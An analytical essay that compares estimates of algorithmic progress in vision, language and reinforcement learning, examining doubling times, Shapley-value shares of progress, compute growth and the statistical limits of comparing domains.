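Dorner's doubling times for reinforcement learning look comparable to the others, but they are based on counts of samples instead of operations, and his ranges are not confidence intervals.

Converting samples to compute requires a second trend:

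growth of compute efficiency = growth of sample efficiency − growth of compute per sample

Suppose sample efficiency doubles every 12 months for five years, a 32-fold gain. The change in compute efficiency also depends on the trend in compute per sample, which nobody has measured. If compute per sample also rises 32-fold over those years, compute efficiency doesn't improve. If compute per sample doubles every 24 months instead, so does compute efficiency.

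The standard error formula also gives meaningless results for the ranges. For state-based control, the limits of 5 and 24 months would give a standard error of about 0.4, which is meaningless because they are just the lowest and highest of ten point estimates.

Reinforcement learning allows a comparison within a single method, with the same units and the same kind of learning curves. The average doubling time is 11 months for state-based control and 5 months for pixel-based control. Even this gap may partly reflect a stronger focus on using fewer samples in pixel-based work.

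Doubling times also vary between individual tasks. Across the ten estimates for state-based control, one standard deviation on the log scale is a factor of about 1.6. This is larger than the central ratio between vision and language in either version, though part of the spread is noise. Dorner expects even more variation among other types of problem, such as games in which rewards are hard to find.

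### The method matters more than the domain

Two methods are available for both vision and language, which makes it possible to change the method and the domain separately.

| Method | Vision (months) | Language (months) | Vision divided by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 9.0 | 8.4 (preprint), 6.1 (published) | 1.1, 1.5 |
| Fixed score | 16 | 11.7 and 16.6 (two reference models) | 1.4, 1.0 |

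Switching from regression to a fixed score multiplies the vision estimate by 1.8 and the published language estimate by 1.9 to 2.7. Switching from language to vision within one method changes the estimate by a factor of at most 1.5. The difference between methods is not statistically significant for vision either (z is about 1.1, using the rough interval of 13 to 22 months for the re-trained networks). But switching to a fixed score raises the estimate in both domains, while switching domains makes almost no difference for one of the two reference models.

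Comparisons that mix methods can therefore give opposite answers. Comparing the 16 months from re-trained image classifiers with the 6.1 months from the language regression makes progress in vision look 2.6 times slower than in language, but comparing the 9 months from the vision regression with the 16.6 months from a fixed language score makes it look almost twice as fast.

### Treating domains as a sample

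Forecasters usually want to know about a domain that nobody has measured. A random-effects analysis suits this purpose because it treats the measured domains as a sample from a larger population:

ln(estimated doubling time) = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average over all domains, u is the difference between a particular domain's true value and μ, and e is the error of the estimate. The standard deviation of u, usually written τ, measures how much the true values vary between domains. If τ is zero, all domains share one rate and their estimates can safely be pooled.

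With two domains, the simplest estimate of τ is zero whenever the square of the z-score is below 1, which means the gap is smaller than estimation error alone would produce on average. The square is 0.01 for the preprint and 0.3 for the published version, so the estimate is zero for both. This is no stronger evidence that the rates are equal than the non-significant test was.

Two domains could not settle the matter even if both rates were known exactly. Estimating a standard deviation from a few values is very imprecise:

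| Number of domains, all measured perfectly | 95% interval for the true spread, as a multiple of the observed spread |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

Adding a compute-based estimate for reinforcement learning would move the analysis from the first row to the second. Real estimates also have errors, which widen all these intervals. An analyst could instead put a prior on τ, but with two or three domains the result would mostly reflect the prior.

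The estimated doubling time for an unmeasured domain depends heavily on how much domains are assumed to differ. Pooling the vision estimate with the published language estimate, weighted by precision, gives a doubling time of 7.3 months. If all domains share one rate, the 95% interval is 3.7 to 14 months, which is narrower than either study's own interval. If domains typically differ from the average by a factor of 1.5, the plausible range for an unmeasured domain is 2.2 to 24 months. If they typically differ by a factor of 2, it is 1.2 to 44 months. The data fit all three assumptions.

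### Adjusting a borrowed rate

Some forecasters have used judgement to deal with this uncertainty. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model scales the growth rate for vision by a domain transfer multiplier, which came from an internal poll. The multiplier has a log-normal distribution, and its natural logarithm has a mean of −0.410 and a standard deviation of 0.488. The median multiplier is e^−0.41 = 0.66, which makes the doubling time about 1.5 times longer than in vision. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from 0.36 to 1.24, and there is a 20% chance that progress is faster than in vision.

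The doubling time depends on the baseline. The main text gives 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for vision, a doubling time of 9 months, and applying the median multiplier changes this to about 14 months. The appendix uses an average of 0.55, or 6.6 months, which becomes about 10 months. The appendix figure seems to be left over from an earlier version, because the 80% interval of its distribution, 0.35 to 0.75, is identical to that of a staff poll that the vision estimate later replaced.

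*The prospect of an AI winter*, a 2023 essay forecasting AI investment, makes a similar adjustment. It takes the interval of 4 to 25 months for vision and assumes that doubling times are 50% longer for transformers. A commenter replied that only the rate for computer vision was really known, and that other tasks might be very different.

Both adjustments were made before the language regression and assumed slower progress than in vision. The central estimates for language were slightly faster. The adjustments could still be right, because the interval for the ratio of the language growth rate to the vision growth rate is 0.4 to 5.6, which includes 0.66. Progress may also differ between models that could transform the economy and models that predict text.

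The measured ratio is less certain than the poll, with a standard error of 0.68 on the log scale against 0.49. If we use language as a proxy for transformative models and weight the two sources by precision, which still gives the poll most of the weight, the multiplier rises from 0.66 to about 0.87, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 1.9.

### Reasons to expect equal or different rates

The evidence for similar rates is that the central estimates are close. Like Ho and colleagues, Dorner describes his rates as comparable to those found elsewhere in deep learning. Similar rates are also plausible because the domains share much of their technology. The transformer began in translation and spread to image classification, and general improvements in training methods can help any neural network. Shared inventions would tend to keep long-run rates similar, even if each domain adopted them at different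 times.

Evidence from the rest of computing, however, suggests that the rate of algorithmic progress does differ between fields. In their preprint, Ho and colleagues report that some fields of computer science stagnate while others improve rapidly. They cite a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms in which only 30–43% improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size. Erdil and Besiroglu report from the same survey that around half of the families improved little or not at all.

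Doubling times can differ even between closely related problems. Linear programming finds the best allocation of resources under simple constraints, and a harder variant requires some quantities to be whole numbers. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made solvers 9 times faster on the basic problem and 50 times faster on the harder one, according to work cited in both papers. Those gains correspond to doubling times of about 72 and 40 months.

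Rates of progress also change within a field. The preprint cites one linear programming solver that sped up more than 1,000-fold between 1988 and 1995, a doubling time of about 8 months. If two domains are compared over different periods, such a change could look like a difference between domains, but the vision and language datasets cover nearly the same years.

Within machine learning, the best sign that doubling times really differ is the gap between Hernandez and Brown's estimates of 16 months for image classification and 6 months for translation. This 2.7-fold gap would be statistically significant if the translation estimate were accurate to within a factor of about 2.6 either way, but that estimate comes from a single pair of systems, which is too little data to determine its accuracy.

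The wider record of algorithmic progress makes exactly equal rates unlikely, so it is more useful to ask how much the rates differ. Classical algorithms are an imperfect guide to the size of the differences, because a better method for linear programming rarely helps with sorting or factoring, whereas neural networks for images and text share many parts. Re-training old and new systems in several domains, with the same rules for choosing scores and counting operations, would measure the differences more directly.

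## Whether the algorithmic share differs between domains

Algorithms seem to account for more of the progress in vision than in language. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 25% to 70% of the gains in image classification to algorithms, while Ho and colleagues attribute 5% to 40% of the gains in language models to them. Both teams calculated these shares as Shapley values.

### Ranges across pairs of models

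Both ranges show how the share varies between pairs of models, and neither is a confidence interval. Each team paired some well-known earlier models with later ones and used its fitted equation to divide the predicted improvement in each pair among the causes. For vision, 25% is the lowest share among 11 pairs and 70% is the highest. Each study uses the same best estimates of the coefficients for every pair, so its range does not reflect uncertainty in those coefficients. Ho and colleagues describe their shares as "for illustrative purposes only". Their summary of 5% to 40% fits the preprint's table better than the published table, which reaches 43.8%.

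The vision equation assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, so the shares differ between pairs mainly because compute and data grew at different speeds. From ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14, the published share is 45.3% for compute and 24.6% for algorithms that save compute. Both act through the same term of the equation, so compute grew about 45.3/24.6 = 1.84 times as fast as algorithmic efficiency. The coefficients imply that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.06 months, so compute doubled roughly every 8.06/1.84 = 4.4 months.

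| Pair of image classifiers | Algorithmic share | Implied doubling time of training compute (months) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 18 |
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 14 |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 5.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 | 30.1% | 4.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 3.3 |

The algorithmic share falls steadily as compute grows faster. (The original table also lists the total gain for each pair, and two of those entries must be wrong. It gives 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 13.8 from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, but only 27.6 from AlexNet to ViT-e. The shares are probably unaffected, since they fit the pattern above.)

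Both teams report that algorithms contributed less in later years. Ho and colleagues consider whether algorithmic progress slowed after the transformer, but think it more likely that spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved. Their Shapley values could not have revealed a slowdown, because their preferred equation also assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress.

### Pairs from similar years

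Choosing pairs from similar years removes one obvious source of difference:

| Approximate period | Vision pair | Share | Language pair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2016 | AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | RNN to LSTM | 43.8% |
| 2012 to 2020–21 | AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | RNN to Gopher | 21.7% |
| 2016–18 to 2020–21 | ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 | 30.1% | Transformer to Gopher | 12.9% |

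The vision share is about twice the language share, with ratios from 1.6 to 2.3. The three rows all use the same two equations, so they are not independent confirmations. The gap in the last row is 17 percentage points, but the two pairs still differ in several ways.

One difference is that the vision shares divide a gain in accuracy, while the language shares divide a fall in perplexity. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their vision calculation with log-odds in place of accuracy, no algorithmic share moved by more than 1.4 points. This suggests that the vision shares don't depend much on which of those two measures is used, but it doesn't show how vision and language would compare on a single scale.

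The equations also attribute progress differently. The vision equation attributes 24.5% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 to growth in the number of images, separately from compute, while the language equation divides the gains from scale between parameters and text.

The choice of starting model has little effect on the algorithmic share. The pair in the last row starts with a 2018 Transformer, after the switch away from recurrent networks. Starting with the 2016 LSTM includes that switch but raises the share only from 12.9% to 13.9%. The preferred equation has no separate term for transformers and spreads their benefit evenly over the years, so it can't attribute extra progress to algorithms when a pair spans the transformer's invention.

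Compute also grew faster in the language pair. Epoch AI's table of language and vision models lists 4.5 × 10^19 operations for the Transformer and 6.3 × 10^23 for Gopher, a 14,000-fold increase in just over three years. At that rate, compute doubled every 2.8 months, compared with the 4.4 months implied for the vision pair.

### How much noise the shares contain

The two versions of the language study give a first indication of how noisy these estimates are. Algorithms account for 24.6% of the gains from the 2012 RNN to GPT-2 in the preprint and 32.9% in the published version, which uses corrected data. This 8-point difference is about half the gap between vision and language in the last row of the table.

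However, that pair moved more than any other. Eight of the twelve shares changed by less than a percentage point, and the share from the Transformer to Gopher only rose from 12.8% to 12.9%. The shares changed little even though the preferred doubling time fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months, because they depend more on how much the loss falls each year, and that estimate hardly changed.

Stability between the versions says little about sampling error, because most of the models are the same. The published coefficients allow a rough estimate. If we treat each Shapley share as proportional to its coefficient and the errors as mostly uncorrelated, the standard error is about 9 points for ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 and 7 points for Transformer to Gopher. (The exception is the two year coefficients for language, whose errors partly cancel. Their sum was negative in 5.1% of bootstrap draws, which indicates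 its standard error.)

| | Algorithmic share | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vision, ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 | 30% | 12% to 49% |
| Language, Transformer to Gopher | 13% | −1% to 27% |
| Difference | 17 points | −6 to 40 points |

A gap this large would appear about 15% of the time if the true shares were equal. This calculation approximates curved equations with straight lines, and it uses standard errors that are doubtful for vision, where the fit had several optima. Even so, it shows that the gap could easily be noise, even before accounting for the differences in measure and equation.

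### The share from growth rates

A simpler definition puts both domains in the same units. It divides the algorithmic growth rate by the growth rate of effective compute, which in doubling times becomes:

algorithmic share = compute doubling time / (algorithmic doubling time + compute doubling time)

Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of roughly 6 months for training compute. The table uses this figure for both domains, then shows the algorithmic share if compute doubles only once a year. The ranges come from the 95% intervals for the algorithmic doubling times.

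| Estimate | Algorithmic doubling time (months) | Share if compute doubles every 6 months | Share if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 8.95 | 40% (19 to 63%) | 57% (32 to 77%) |
| Language, preferred equation | 6.1 | 50% (29 to 71%) | 66% (45 to 83%) |
| Language, pooled equations | 7.5 | 44% (20 to 87%) | 62% (33 to 93%) |

By this definition, algorithms contribute slightly more in language than in vision, the reverse of the Shapley result, but the intervals are far wider than the gap. When compute grows equally fast in both domains, the odds of the share (the share divided by one minus the share) are proportional to the algorithmic growth rate, so comparing the shares is the same test as comparing the doubling times and gives the same non-significant result. If vision's true share were 40%, the two studies would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if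 the language share were below about 9% or above 82%.

Ho and colleagues make a similar calculation and attribute slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute to physical compute. Their figures for the growth in physical compute are not quite consistent. Doubling every 6 months for nine years gives a 260,000-fold increase, but they report about a million-fold in the text and 17 million-fold in a chart. The algorithmic share is not very sensitive to this difference. With a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, the share is 44%, 42% and 38% respectively.

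### Compute growth by domain

Because the share depends on how fast compute grows, comparing domains requires a separate estimate of that growth for each. Epoch AI, in an analysis of models released up to May 2024, gives several for language:

| Models | Yearly growth in compute (90% interval) | Doubling time (months) | Algorithmic share for language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable AI models since 2010 | 4.1-fold (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 | 44% (19 to 87%) |
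| Notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5-fold (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 | 33% (13 to 80%) |
| Ten largest language models, after mid-2020 | 5.0-fold (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 | 41% (17 to 85%) |

The shares use the pooled doubling time of 7.5 months, and their ranges reflect only its 95% interval. Uncertainty in compute growth affects the shares much less. For vision, varying the compute growth rate for all notable models across its whole interval changes the share only from 38% to 42%.

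Epoch AI thinks the 9.5-fold rate reflects language models catching up with the largest systems in other areas, which they did around 2020. Which row to use therefore depends partly on the period. The 9.5-fold rate suits a comparison that starts with the transformer, but it would be wrong for the language regression's full period, 2012 to 2023.

None of the main trends in that analysis is for vision, so a vision figure has to be estimated indirectly. Epoch AI reports that the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute before 2020. In its table, compute for the largest language model rose from 2.6 × 10^18 operations in January 2013 to 3.3 × 10^22 in October 2019, doubling about every 6 months. If compute for the largest vision models grew at the same rate, the algorithmic share for vision over those years is still about 40%. This check is rough because most of the image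 classifiers in the regression were not the largest vision models of their time.

After 2020, language models pulled ahead of standalone vision models in compute and stayed ahead. If compute for vision then doubled every 12 months, its algorithmic share rises to 57%. Compute doubling times of 3.7 months for language and 6 months for vision give algorithmic shares of 33% and 40%, which again puts vision higher. Which domain has the larger share depends on the compute trend one chooses.

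For this reason, a forecaster should use another domain's algorithmic doubling time rather than its algorithmic share. Applying vision's 40% share to a domain where compute doubles every 3.7 months implies that algorithms there double effective compute every 5.6 months, much faster than the 9 months measured in vision. If compute growth slowed to one doubling every 12 months, the same share would imply an algorithmic doubling time of 18 months.

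### Why one language model pair gives 13% or 47%

The growth-rate shares for language are several times larger than the 12.9% Shapley share for progress from the Transformer to Gopher. The table changes one step of the calculation at a time to show where the difference comes from. All four rows use the published coefficients, which imply an algorithmic doubling time of 6.6 months.

| Calculation | Algorithmic share |
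|---|---|
| Growth rates, with compute doubling every 6 months | 47% |
| Growth rates, with the recorded compute of the two models | 29% |
| Growth rates, with the equation's own measures of size and text | 21% |
| Shapley value | 12.9% |

The first drop, from 47% to 29%, reflects the unusually fast growth of compute between these two models.

The second comes from how the regression counts text. The published shares imply that Gopher had about 1,100 times as many parameters as the Transformer and 2,900 times as much text. Multiplying these suggests a 3-million-fold increase in compute, but the recorded increase is 14,000-fold. The Transformer was trained on its small dataset a couple of hundred times, and the regression does not count this repetition as extra text even though it used compute, so scaling looks larger than it was.

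The final drop comes from a difference between the two definitions. In the language equation, a year of better algorithms lowers the text term by about 3.8%, the same as using 3.5 times as much text. Parameters have a stronger effect, so lowering the parameter term by 3.8% takes only 1.6 times as many parameters. The Shapley value compares reductions in perplexity directly, so it attributes most of the improvement to the 1,100-fold increase in parameters.

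The vision equation has only one compute term, so this last problem hardly arises. From ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14, the algorithmic share is 30.1% by the Shapley value and 35% by growth rates (24.6/(24.6 + 45.3)), mostly because the Shapley value credits images separately. By growth rates, the two model pairs from similar years have algorithmic shares of 35% for vision and 29% for language. Using this definition for both domains shrinks the gap from 17 points to 6 without changing the data, so most of the gap comes from how the two studies define and calculate the share.

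### A bootstrap of the difference

Pairing bootstrap draws from the two studies would give a better test of whether the algorithmic shares differ, and would also improve the comparison of doubling times. Both teams released the code and data needed to do this, so it requires no new training runs.

The analyst would resample whole papers from each dataset, refit both equations, and calculate an algorithmic share for each domain over the same years, such as 2016 to 2021. The analyst would then subtract a randomly chosen resampled estimate for language from each of several thousand for vision, and the middle 95% of the differences would be the interval.

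The algorithmic share in each domain should be calculated twice, first with the compute growth that actually occurred there and then with the same compute growth for both domains. The first calculation would show whether algorithms contributed a different fraction of progress in each domain, and the second would show whether any difference comes from the algorithms themselves. If a gap appeared only in the first calculation, differences in compute spending would explain it.

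Some draws will have a negative rate of algorithmic progress, and therefore usually a negative share. The analyst should keep them, because discarding them would raise the average share, particularly in language, where negative draws are more common.

A comparison has to handle the choice of equation the same way in both domains. The language study has more than a dozen equations that can be pooled, but the main vision results come from only one, so someone would first have to fit several plausible alternatives to the image classifiers.

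The result would probably be inconclusive. If the standard error of the difference is close to the roughly estimated 12 points, the true Shapley shares would have to differ by about 33 points, nearly twice the apparent gap, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving that threshold would take about four times as much independent data in both domains. The bootstrap also would not account for any bias from records that are less accurate in one domain than in the other.
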